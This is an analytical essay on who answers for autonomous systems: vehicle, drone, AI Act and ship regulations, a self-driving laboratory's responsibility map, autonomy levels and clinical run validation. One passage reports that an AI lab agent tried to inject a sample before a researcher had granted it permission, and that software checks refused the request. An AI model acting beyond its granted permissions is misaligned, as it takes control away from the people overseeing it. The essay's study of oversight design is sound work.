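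Suppose an empty self-driving taxi runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The insurer pays the cyclist. Ministers can then act against the self-driving entity simply because its vehicle broke a traffic rule. They can order it to prevent a repetition or make amends, or impose a financial penalty. Regulations may tie the maximum penalty to the company's turnover. The self-driving entity avoids these measures only if a failure by the licensed operating company wholly caused the offence.

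#### The nominated individual

Section 15 lets ministers require a self-driving entity or licensed operating company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the government under the scheme. The individual has to consent, like the volunteer Champagne and Tonkens proposed, but only has to make sure the company's information is complete and true, which is a narrower job and one a person can actually do.

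The Act concentrates on information because the regulator will rely on each company's own safety evidence. The Law Commissions, the public bodies whose 2022 report was the basis for the Act, found that existing law on corporate manslaughter, fraud and workplace safety did not adequately cover a company that misled the regulator. The robotaxi company Cruise showed the danger in 2023, when it gave American officials an incomplete account of a crash.

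Sections 20, 24 and 25 create the main offences:

- Under section 20, a company commits an offence if it fails to provide information that ministers have formally demanded, or fails to take reasonable steps to produce an employee for interview. The maximum prison sentence is two years.
- Under section 24, it commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety information that it had to provide. The maximum is five years.
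- Section 25 applies when the missing or false information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The maximum is 14 years.

A company cannot go to prison, so these sentences matter only for individuals. Under section 26, if the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company has a similar defence, but a court must ignore it when deciding the case against the nominee. The court could therefore convict the nominee even if the company has a good defence. This makes sense if the company built a careful reporting system and the nominee left a warning about faulty brakes unread for a month. It would be harsh on a nominee who received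 too little help to check the reports.

Section 27 is less strict on senior managers, meaning people who play a significant role in deciding how the company, or the relevant part of it, is run. They commit the company's offence only if they consented to it or connived in it. The 1974 workplace safety law also covers managers whose neglect led to the company's offence. A director of a self-driving company who never asked whether its safety reports were accurate would probably not be liable under section 27, while the nominee would have to prove diligence in court.

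That difference gives a company a reason to nominate somebody junior. Section 15 sets no minimum rank and gives the nominee no right to see the engineers' data, although regulations made under it could add such conditions. The Senior Managers regime in banking is stricter about who holds a post and leaves the burden of proof with the regulator.

The 14-year offence in section 25 seems to apply to nominees and managers as well, although sections 26 and 27 do not mention it. Section 25 covers any "person" who has committed the underlying offence under section 24, and a nominee or manager convicted through sections 26 and 27 has committed that offence. Section 24 also covers anyone, at any level, who destroys or alters safety information to keep the truth from the government.

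#### Questioning the people who know

The nominee may not know why the taxi passed the red light. The Act lets ministers issue a notice requiring a company to produce a particular employee, or someone from a described group such as the engineers who worked on traffic-light recognition. The notice can also cover former staff and contractors, even if they live abroad. A person identified in the notice commits an offence by refusing to attend without a reasonable excuse or by knowingly giving a misleading answer.

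Prosecutors generally cannot use what people say in these interviews against them in a criminal trial, but one exception covers the Act's own offences about information. An engineer who admits to a mistake in the code is therefore better protected than one who admits to hiding it. People working in a just culture distinguish mistakes from concealment in much the same way.

No named individual answers for whether the vehicle is safe enough to keep driving. If the taxi company discovers that its software misreads some traffic lights, reports this accurately and leaves the taxis on the road, the nominee has done their job. Ministers can suspend the vehicle's authorisation and penalise the company, but the executive who decided to keep the taxis running has committed no offence under sections 24 to 27.

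Most of the Act takes effect only when ministers bring it into force, and they cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has passed through Parliament. In June 2025, the government said it would bring forward permits for pilot passenger services to spring 2026 and implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, Britain had no authorised self-driving entity in late 2026, and so no nominated individual.

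### The proposed American rule for drones

Most commercial drone flights in the United States now operate under Part 107, an older rule that makes a licensed remote pilot responsible for each flight. The proposed Part 108 would place the duty to comply on the operating company, according to the law firm Pillsbury. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that, as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, partly because a drone has no responsible person on board.

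The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor. According to the text quoted by Pilot Institute, this person is "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safety and security of all the company's drone flights. The supervisor would have to make sure that flights comply with the regulations and stay within the aircraft's limits, and that staff have the training they need.

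Part 107 already uses nearly the same wording for the remote pilot in command, who has final authority over a single drone, much as a ship's master does over a ship. The proposal would apply it to a supervisor who does not handle the drones and may oversee many of them. A company with a permit for package delivery could have up to 100 aircraft, and one with a full operating certificate could have more. A supervisor can reasonably answer for routes, training and working hours on that scale, but it is much less clear what being "directly responsible" for one landing would mean.

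Flight coordinators would be closer to the individual flight, and the FAA says they would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. They would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the drone's make and model, and another five hours every 12 months to stay current. The FAA's summary describes the coordinator as a required position, but NBAA points out that the proposed text requires one only where the manufacturer's operating instructions call for it. Those instructions would also set how many drones one coordinator may oversee.

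The manufacturer would therefore decide whether anyone has to watch a particular flight and how many others that person may watch at the same time. It takes no orders from the operating company's supervisor and has a commercial interest in selling drones that need few staff. A cautious operating company could appoint more coordinators than the instructions require, but it would have to pay for them while competitors might not.

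Industry groups also objected that coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of controlling the aircraft directly, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments. A coordinator might therefore have a duty to intervene without enough control to fulfill it. For example, a coordinator might be able to tell a drone to land but not steer it away from a playground on the way down.

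#### Qualifications and penalties

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need an FAA pilot's certificate, but the company would have to determine that they were qualified. NBAA warned that this could leave key managers without aviation expertise and companies without "a clear structure of accountability". It recommended that the FAA set minimum qualifications, though lower than those for managers at charter airlines. NBAA's members fly crewed aircraft in the same airspace, so they have an interest in who manages the drones. But NBAA also asked for lighter rules on almost everything else in its letter, which makes its request for a stricter rule here more persuasive.

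The Transportation Security Administration would still require supervisors, coordinators and some other staff to undergo security checks, which could cover watchlists, immigration status and criminal records. The government would use these checks to determine whether a supervisor was a security risk, but would leave the company to decide whether that person knew how to run an air operation.

Dropping the certificate for Part 108 supervisors also removes a penalty. The FAA can bar a Part 107 pilot who flies recklessly from the job by suspending or revoking the pilot's certificate. Under Part 108, it could take away the company's permit or operating certificate and use its general powers to seek fines, but it would have no simple way to stop a careless supervisor from taking the same job at another company.

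The proposal does make the people involved easier to find, because companies would have to record the names of the operations staff assigned to each flight, along with its time, route and purpose. If a drone crashed, an investigator could identify those staff from the record, even if the supervisor was asleep at the time.

The rule was not yet law in early December 2026. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the public submitted more than a million comments. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and that the FAA had a statutory deadline of 7 December to issue it. When the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked about right of way and the devices that let aircraft detect one another, not about supervisors or coordinators. The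 final text could still differ from the proposal on any of these points.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers many more uses of AI than the British and American schemes and divides duties differently. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority in the course of its work. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a hospital that uses the software to hire nurses is a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including this kind of recruitment software.

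Many of the machines in the earlier examples fall outside these duties. The Act leaves the detailed rules for cars, civil aircraft, drones and ships' equipment largely to the EU's separate laws on those products. It also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could include the planning software in a university's self-driving laboratory. The Act is still a useful comparison because it has the most explicit statement of what an institution owes to the person who oversees an autonomous system.

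A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also run a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. Before selling the high-risk system, the provider must issue a signed declaration that it meets the law's requirements, giving the name and position of the person who signed on the provider's behalf. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to deal with the authorities, but this representative can be another company.

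Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the hospital, that could be a recruiter who understands how the ranking works and has the power to reject it. The hospital would not comply if it gave the job to a temporary assistant who had to accept the top ten names, even if the assistant read them carefully.

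The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Part 108 would give the supervisor final authority in a single phrase. Article 26 is the strongest of the three schemes on this point because it requires the institution to provide the conditions needed to exercise such authority.

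Article 26 is weaker on identifying the overseer. It does not require the deployer to give that person's name to a regulator or to record who was on duty, so an inspector who visits the hospital may have to work out from staff rotas who was overseeing the software. The main exception concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For most uses of these systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must identify them.

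The fines apply to institutions. A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts in each case. The scale sets no penalty for the employee who oversees the system or the manager who signed the declaration, though national laws may hold them liable in other ways. Each country also decides how far it will fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face little or no fine in one country and a large one in another.

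These duties also do not apply yet. Those for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws a year later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had taken effect on 27 July and postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, Article 26 does not require deployers to appoint anyone.

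### What the three schemes leave open

| | Britain: Automated Vehicles Act | United States: proposed Part 108 | EU: AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | An individual whom the company may have to nominate, with their consent | An operations supervisor, and flight coordinators where the manufacturer's instructions call for them | The person who signs the provider's declaration; the deployer chooses an overseer but need not publish the name |
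| What they answer for | The truth and completeness of information given to the government | The supervisor for all the company's flights, the coordinator for flights in progress | The signatory for the declaration, the overseer for watching the system in use |
| What power the law gives them | None specified | Final authority for the supervisor, intervention for the coordinator | Authority, training and support for the overseer |
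| Personal penalty | Prison or a fine, unless they prove due diligence | No certificate to lose; fines possible under general powers | None on the Act's own scale of fines |
| Penalty for the institution | Fines, orders and loss of authorisation | Fines and loss of permit or certificate | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| Main gap | The decision to keep an unsafe vehicle running | Minimum qualifications for managers | A named person whom a regulator can question |
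| Start date | Planned for the second half of 2027 | Final rule due by 7 December 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 |

None of the three regimes matches power and penalty well. The British nominee faces the heaviest personal penalty but has no statutory right to the data needed to avoid it. The EU overseer must have authority and support, yet may remain anonymous. The American supervisor has a title and final authority, but faces very little penalty under the rule for using that authority badly.

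All three also do little to hold the person who controls the money accountable. Suppose a delivery company's finance director refuses to pay for new sensors. The supervisor protests, the company tells the regulator the truth, and a machine with a worn sensor injures someone. If the machine were a van in Britain, the company could face penalties, but the nominee would have a clean record and the finance director would have committed none of the information offences. If it were a drone in the United States, the supervisor would be "directly responsible", although the FAA's description of the role includes no control over spending. The supervisor's only real protection would be to ground the drones and accept the resulting dispute with the company.

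An overseer under the EU scheme would be in a similar position. "Support" might reasonably include money for repairs, but if the deployer failed to provide it, the deployer would be fined, not whoever refused the request.

Older, more general laws can sometimes make the finance director liable. Britain's 1974 workplace safety law allows prosecutors to charge a director whose neglect led to the company's offence, and it could apply to the university official who refused to repair the emergency stop. A prosecutor would still have to show who made the decision. That is much easier if, before the system's first run, the institution put one senior person in charge of its upkeep, gave that person the budget, and recorded both the appointment and the budget.

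## What the project lead authorises

Once the university has put someone in charge of the system's upkeep, the project lead must still decide whether the system may run and on what terms. The lead judges the evidence of safety, sets the operating limits, chooses how much the system may do without a person, assigns operators, approves changes, hands over command when going off duty, and withdraws the system when it should no longer run. Other people take part in most of these decisions, so before the first run somebody has to write down who does what.

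### The responsibility map

King (2026), who helped to build an early robot scientist called Adam, wants every institution that deploys an autonomous scientific system to draw up a "responsibility map" in advance (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). The map should show who may approve each kind of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend the system, who checks its conclusions, who investigates failures, who reports them, and who is legally and ethically responsible for the outcome.

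King assigns responsibility according to each person's control, foresight, ability to prevent the harm and formal duties, rather than placing all of it on whoever presses the final button. On that basis, a map for the laboratory that caught fire might have looked like this:

| Duty | Who holds it | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise experiments | The project lead for routine reactions; the lead and the head of laboratory safety together above an agreed temperature | A second person would have reviewed the temperature limit |
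| Monitor runs | The operator on shift, by name | The night operator would have known that passing a run meant checking it |
| Suspend the system | The operator for a run, the lead for a campaign, the head of laboratory safety for the whole laboratory | Someone other than the lead could have ended night work while the emergency stop was broken |
| Verify conclusions | A chemist who did not plan the campaign | Nothing, because the fire did not arise from a wrong result |
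| Investigate failures | A safety officer from another department | The lead would not have investigated the lead's own limit |
| Report incidents | The head of laboratory safety, with a deputy | Nobody could have assumed that a colleague had told the regulator |
| Answer for the outcome | The lead for the temperature limit, the operator for the check, the official with the maintenance budget for the emergency stop, and the university as employer | An inspector would have known whom to question about each fault |

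The last row needs several names. If the university had entered only the project lead's name, the official who left the emergency stop broken would not have had to account for it.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, divides responsibility differently. Principal investigators answer for the purpose and ethics of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the operating limits, and equipment suppliers for hardware that stays within those limits. Under this division, the excessive temperature limit would have been a safety engineer's mistake. The advantage is that the person who wants the result does not decide how hot the reaction may get. However, a safety engineer may know less about the reaction than the lead, and many small laboratories do not have one. A laboratory can keep most of the advantage by having the lead propose a limit and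 someone from outside the project countersign it.

King also warns that a nominal approver who is not equipped to intervene can create an illusion of accountability. A university could test its map by asking each person on it what they can see and switch off during a run.

### Evidence and operating limits

The fullest legal model of the lead's role is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for shipping. IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Countries may choose whether to apply it. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 at the latest, which would take effect in January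 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

A company that wants to run an autonomous ship first describes how the ship will operate. The flag state, which is the country where the ship is registered, then reviews the preliminary design and the results of simulations and trials. To get final approval, the ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. While trials continue, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate that limits the ship to a particular area and period, and the company should add safeguards that the finished design will not need. A laboratory could similarly start with mild reactions, run in the daytime with a chemist in the room.

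The code also calls for remote operators to take part in realistic trials before the ship is certified. If the night operator had taken part in one, somebody would probably have pressed the emergency stop and found that it did not work.

Under this process, the company that wants the ship to sail does not judge its own evidence. In a university, the project lead may judge the evidence for their own project, perhaps a month before a grant runs out. Kasimatis, in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, expects flag states and the companies they authorise to keep assessing each project separately, using that project's risk assessment and test results. Kasimatis writes for DNV, which sells such assessments, but IMO does tie the amount of documentation to how novel and risky a ship is.

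The approval holds only within the ship's "operational envelope", the code's term for operating limits. The envelope covers the waters, traffic and weather the ship can handle, the data connection it needs, and how tasks are divided between people and software. Under the code, if one system fails but the ship can stay within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If it leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the company has planned and tested. If the fallback is not enough, people turn to a contingency plan. In the laboratory, a failed camera on a robot arm might put the system in a degraded state. Losing the temperature reading would require a fallback, such as turning off the heater and leaving the cooling on. If the temperature still rose, the contingency plan would be to evacuate the building.

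*Safe-SDL* describes how a controller could enforce a limit like the one on temperature. Let *T* be the temperature and *T*max the highest the lead will allow. The remaining margin is *h* = *T*max − *T*. The controller accepts a command only if the margin shrinks no faster than a fixed fraction, γ, of its current size per minute. The rate of heating must therefore satisfy

d*T*/d*t* ≤ γ(*T*max − *T*).

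If γ is 0.1 per minute and the limit is 150 °C, the reaction may heat by up to 5 °C per minute at 100 °C, by up to 1 °C per minute at 140 °C, and not at all at 150 °C. When the planning software commands faster heating, the controller adjusts the command only as much as needed to satisfy the rule.

This protects the laboratory only if the lead has chosen the right limit. If the reaction becomes dangerous at 120 °C, a controller with a limit of 150 °C will still allow heating of 3 °C per minute at that temperature. The equipment must also be able to control the temperature. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no safe command is available to the controller.

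The lead may therefore also need to limit other quantities. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, the planning software proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the safety software rejects the plan, and the planner changes it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A limit on the heater setting alone would have missed this danger, because the heat would have come from the reaction.

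### Approving a campaign once

A lead cannot approve every action of a system that works through the night, so leads usually approve a campaign instead. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes one such campaign, which used an AI agent in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto. The aim was to find which of six oxidants, at which of four doses, produced the most of a dye compound. People prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand. The agent's job was to choose which samples to inject into an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals, and to interpret the results.

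The agent first drafted a plan for the campaign that covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the volume of each injection, the maximum number of injections and the samples the agent could use. A researcher approved the plan once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent could then choose the order of the samples, run them, repeat failed measurements and end the campaign without asking again. It could not approve its own plan, use a sample outside the plan or delete records. Other software checked each request before it reached the instrument.

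At one point the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one of the 12, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. Most of the others were duplicate requests or conflicts over the instrument.

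The trial shows that software can hold an agent to a plan while nobody is watching, at least for one plate of samples and one instrument, but not that the plan is safe. Liu and colleagues note that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not determine whether an experiment is hazardous. In the laboratory fire, checks of this kind would have confirmed that each run was below the approved temperature and let it start. The agent had also drafted its own limits. A lead who approves such a draft without doing any calculations makes the night operator's mistake on a larger scale, because the approval covers every run in the campaign.

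The limits can also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored measurements to the agent in simulated campaigns with different injection limits. With tight limits, it typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 when samples were taken in random order. When it had 28 injections, enough for every sample, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best sample at the 21st. They ran the 28-injection campaign only once, so the difference may not be reliable. Still, a lead who sets a generous limit to be safe may get a slower search and more runs than the question required.

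### Choosing the level of autonomy

*Safe-SDL* defines six levels of autonomy. At level 0, a person controls everything and the AI only advises. At level 1, a person approves each step. At level 2, the system acts while a person watches continuously. At level 3, the system acts alone within strict limits, with a person on standby. Level 4 needs only periodic oversight, and level 5, with no human involvement, is theoretical.

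King argues that a system's autonomy should rise only after it has proved reliable at a lower level, and that success at analysing scientific papers is no evidence that it can run a chemistry laboratory. *Safe-SDL* allows a system to move from level 2 to level 3 once its record without incidents, "typically hundreds of successful operations", is long enough to support statistical claims about its safety.

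After 300 independent runs without an incident, the project lead can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the incident rate is below about 1 per cent per run. If the chance of an incident in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, 300 runs would still pass without an incident about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For larger numbers of runs, the upper bound at the same confidence level is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

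| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the incident rate | Time needed at 20 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | 5 days |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

At 20 runs a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean an incident every five days. That may be acceptable if an incident is a spilled drop of solvent, but not if it is a fire. A threshold of "hundreds" is therefore too vague unless the lead also states what kind of incident the runs are meant to rule out.

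The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble past ones. Three hundred repeats of a mild reaction reveal little about a reaction near the temperature limit. They also do not show how the system behaves alone, because an operator is watching at level 2. If the operator turned down the heater in four of the 300 runs, the log might show no incidents, but at level 3 an operator might not have reached the heater in time. A lead considering level 3 should count those four runs as failures, which raises the upper bound to about 3 per cent.

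Besides counting clean runs, the lead can test a mechanical switch that cuts power to the heater at a set temperature. *Safe-SDL* combines its rule with simulations and automatic controls. For rare and serious accidents, the safety argument has to rest mostly on such safeguards, since few laboratories will ever complete 30,000 comparable runs.

### Assigning operators

The number of operators needed depends on the level of autonomy and on how many systems each person looks after. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre whose staff have approval to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship, it may have to review the assumptions behind the original approval. A centre that runs several ships should have a separate staffing document for each and a plan for keeping watch over all of them. This prevents a company from counting the same operator as full cover for five ships.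 A project lead who adds a second robot to the night shift should reconsider the staffing in the same way.

The code also expects crew and remote operators to be able and prepared at all times to take over from the software. Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that human oversight is in tension with the code's definition of an autonomous system as one that acts without human intervention. The two are logically compatible, since a system can steer by itself while a person stands ready, but combining them is difficult in practice. If people must always be ready to take over every function, a company cannot save much labour by making the ship autonomous, and it will be tempted to treat someone who is busy with another ship as ready.

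Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, applies similar ideas to software agents. It keeps people accountable for what agents do. Senior decision makers set the goals and permitted uses, product teams design and test the agents, security staff protect them, and users also have duties. Companies should set out in contracts what outside suppliers are responsible for. The framework recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends regular checks on whether this oversight works, since people tend to trust a system too much once it has performed well. The framework assigns duties to groups of staff, so a company that followed it would still have to name the individuals responsible.

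Before assigning an operator to the night shift, the lead should confirm that the operator can recognise a dangerous run, has practised stopping one, and will have enough time to check each run they are asked to approve.

### Approving changes

A software update weakens the case for autonomy because the 300 clean runs are evidence about the old version. If the laboratory replaces the software that plans its reactions, the lead should restart the count of clean runs for any accident that bad planning could cause. The earlier runs may still be good evidence about parts the update did not change, such as the mechanical switch on the heater. The lead also needs to know when an update happens, which can be difficult if an outside supplier runs the AI model and changes it without notice.

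IMO similarly says the company should reassess how a ship operates after any change to its hardware, software, operation or management. If the change affects how the ship works, the company should repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment. Major modifications, including software updates that may affect stability or security, can also lead to a new inspection. This is more practical than repeating the whole approval after every update, but it relies on someone correctly judging which parts a change affects.

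Replaying old data offers a partial check. A laboratory could give the old and new versions of its planning software the same stored results, as Liu and colleagues did with their agent, and compare the experiments each version selects. But a replay only covers experiments already run. If the new version proposed a hotter reaction than any in the archive, the replay could not show whether that reaction would catch fire.

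A person can change the limits too. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went directly into the campaign's record without another approval. This made little difference, since the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But if the limit had been a maximum temperature, someone could have raised it the same way, without further review. Changing a limit should require at least the same approval as setting it.

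### Handing over command

At sea, command always belongs to a particular person. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz explains how the code keeps this principle when software steers the ship. A human master should always be responsible for the ship, either on board or at a remote centre. If people are on board, the master should be too. Several masters may serve during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. Before taking over, a master should have enough time, resources and guidance to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the remote centre.

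When a project lead goes on holiday, someone else has to cover the role. If two senior chemists share it without a clear handover, each may assume that the other is reading the alarms. It would be safer for the outgoing lead to tell the deputy which runs are in progress, which alarms are unresolved and what has changed recently. The deputy would take command only after confirming that they understood, and the laboratory would record the time of the handover.

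The code also sets conditions for command. The people in charge should receive clear and timely information, have enough time to understand it, and be able to override the software. Leite Neves da Luz notes that the override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it controls. The ship should store its logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what people and software did.

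Leite Neves da Luz concludes that the main danger is a "capability gap", not necessarily a responsibility gap. In a capability gap, a person has responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. For example, to fulfil the duty to help people in danger at sea, a master on shore can order the ship to sail towards a sinking boat. However clearly the master has been appointed, the order will not save anyone unless the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew.

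This idea distinguishes the people involved in the laboratory fire more usefully than their ranks do. The night operator had a capability gap once the fire started, because the emergency stop did not work. The operator may also have had one earlier, if they lacked the time or training to check the run. The project lead had no capability gap when setting the temperature limit, because there was time to look up or calculate a safe limit.

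The code does not specify who would pay or face punishment after a collision. Kasimatis's list of open questions includes how to divide responsibility in practice between ship, master and remote centre. IMO plans to collect experience before it makes the code binding, and its safety committee was due to work on the arrangements in December 2026. Leite Neves da Luz wants that phase to test handovers between remote centres, poor connections and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Failed attempts would be more useful than a count of voyages without accidents, for much the same reason that 300 clean runs reveal little about the risk of a rare fire.

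### Withdrawing the system

The lead needs to know exactly what each stop control stops. In the Toronto laboratory, a researcher could withdraw the agent's permission to act, cancel what it was currently doing, or press an emergency stop that blocked all further requests. None of these controls interrupted an injection that had already begun. That was reasonable for this instrument, where the separation took seven minutes and normally used 0.2 microlitres of liquid. But a heated reaction already in progress may start a fire, so the laboratory would need a stop that acted directly on the heater, whatever the planning software was doing. Liu and colleagues report that nobody used the stop or the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so the campaign provides no evidence of how well they work.

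Cutting the power is not always safe. A chemical reaction may overheat if its stirrer or cooling pump stops, and a ship that shuts down its engine in a busy channel becomes an obstacle. IMO therefore expects a company to assess the risks of each fallback state and, if necessary, to have more than one available. If an intruder gains control of a remote centre, the company should be able to disconnect the centre through a separate mechanism, while the ship enters a fallback state or another control station takes over.

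The lead can withdraw a system more easily if they decide in advance what would require it. Reasons might include a fire or near miss, an unexplained reading outside the limits, an unapproved change, a missing operator or a broken emergency stop. *Safe-SDL* would automatically lower the level of autonomy after a safety incident or a breach of the limits, and restore it only after someone had found the cause and verified the correction. Such a strict response makes sense because the incident may have exposed a fault that will affect many later runs. The statistics alone would not justify it, since one incident in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the incident rate only from about 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

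A lead who never sees an incident may leave an approval in place for years. Ships have a safeguard against this, because a certificate under the code lapses if the ship misses its scheduled inspections or moves to another country's register. A university could put an end date on each campaign and on the approval of the system. The project lead would then have had to review the temperature limit and watch somebody test the emergency stop to keep the laboratory open at night.

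## How an operator validates a run

On the night of the laboratory fire, the operator approved a run without checking it, so nobody could learn anything about the run from the approval. An approval is useful when it gives the operator's answer to a specific question. The operator has to judge whether a run is fit to start, whether it is fit to continue, and whether its result is fit to use, and the answers can differ. For example, a run that starts properly may give an untrustworthy result, and a reaction that nearly catches fire may still yield excellent data.

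### Three judgements

| Judgement | What the operator looks at | What the record should contain | What the operator asserts by signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to start | The planned steps, the operating limits, the materials loaded, the sensors and the emergency stop | The version of the plan and software, the readings before the start, a name and a time | "I compared this plan with the limits, and the equipment was ready." |
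| Fit to continue | Live readings against the expected range, alarms, and any change the system has made to its plan | The reading that prompted the check, the decision and reason, a name and a time | "I saw these readings at this time, and it was safe to go on." |
| Result fit to use | The raw data, control measurements, interruptions, repeats, and whether the result is plausible | The result, any data left out and why, the intended use, a name and a time | "This result is sound enough for this purpose." |

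An operator who signs the first statement does not vouch for the limits, so even a careful operator would have approved a run that stayed within the laboratory's temperature limit, which was too high. A laboratory that wants its operators to question the limit too has to tell them to, and choose people who know enough chemistry to do it.

The judgement that a run can continue is the easiest to leave unrecorded, because nobody normally signs anything while a run is going well. *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026) recommends that laboratories growing cells or microbes define when the system may act alone and when it may only make suggestions. A person should have to step in whenever a measurement leaves its expected range, and the log should show what the system measured, proposed and did. The laboratory also needs a fallback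 state in case nobody answers an alarm. For example, the system might keep a tank of living cells warm and stirred but stop adding nutrients until someone responds.

How reliable a result must be depends on its use. A rough identification of a compound may be good enough for software choosing its next experiment, since a mistake wastes only one run. The same identification may be too weak for a scientific paper or a decision about a patient. If the operator signs without stating a purpose, a colleague may later treat a provisional result as a confirmed one.

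### The clinical laboratory

Hospital laboratories have long validated runs performed by machines. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) govern US laboratories that test human samples for medical purposes. The analysers in these laboratories have little autonomy, but they process far more samples than a person could follow one by one.

For complex tests, responsibility runs from a laboratory director through supervisors to the testing staff. The director must specify in writing which procedures each person may perform and whether a supervisor has to review results before the laboratory reports them. A technical supervisor sets up quality control and assesses staff competence twice in their first year and annually after that. A general supervisor oversees the daily work. Testing staff run and record the controls, and must correct a problem or tell a supervisor immediately.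 The director can delegate much of this but remains responsible for making sure people do it properly.

In late 2014, the blood-testing company Theranos appointed a nominal laboratory director, a dermatologist who had treated the company's president. The dermatologist later testified to having worked only five to ten hours in the role over several months. Since the end of 2024, CLIA rules have required directors to visit their laboratories at least once every six months, which is still rather lenient.

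#### Accepting or rejecting a run

Staff decide whether to accept a run mainly by testing control samples, whose values they already know. For most numerical tests, they must run at least two controls of different concentrations each day they test patients. The laboratory measures each control many times beforehand to find its mean and its standard deviation (SD), which shows how much the readings normally vary. If a potassium control has a mean of 4.0 millimoles per litre and an SD of 0.1, a reading of 4.25 is 2.5 SD above the mean, and the laboratory's rule determines whether that stops the run.

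If the readings follow a normal distribution and the analyser is working properly, each control will fall within 2 SD of its mean about 95.45 per cent of the time, and two independent controls will both do so about 91.1 per cent of the time (0.9545²). A laboratory that rejects a run when either control falls outside 2 SD will discard about 9 per cent of its good runs. With limits of 3 SD, both controls will pass about 99.5 per cent of the time (0.9973²), and the laboratory will discard only about 0.5 per cent of its good runs.

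Wider limits also miss more faults. The table shows what happens if a worn part shifts both controls up by 2 or 3 SD. The last rule combines two that James Westgard and colleagues proposed for clinical laboratories in 1981.

| Reject the run if | Good runs rejected | Shifts of 2 SD caught | Shifts of 3 SD caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either control is beyond 2 SD | 9% | 75% | 97% |
| Either control is beyond 3 SD | 0.5% | 29% | 75% |
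| Either is beyond 3 SD, or both are beyond 2 SD on the same side | 0.6% | 41% | 87% |

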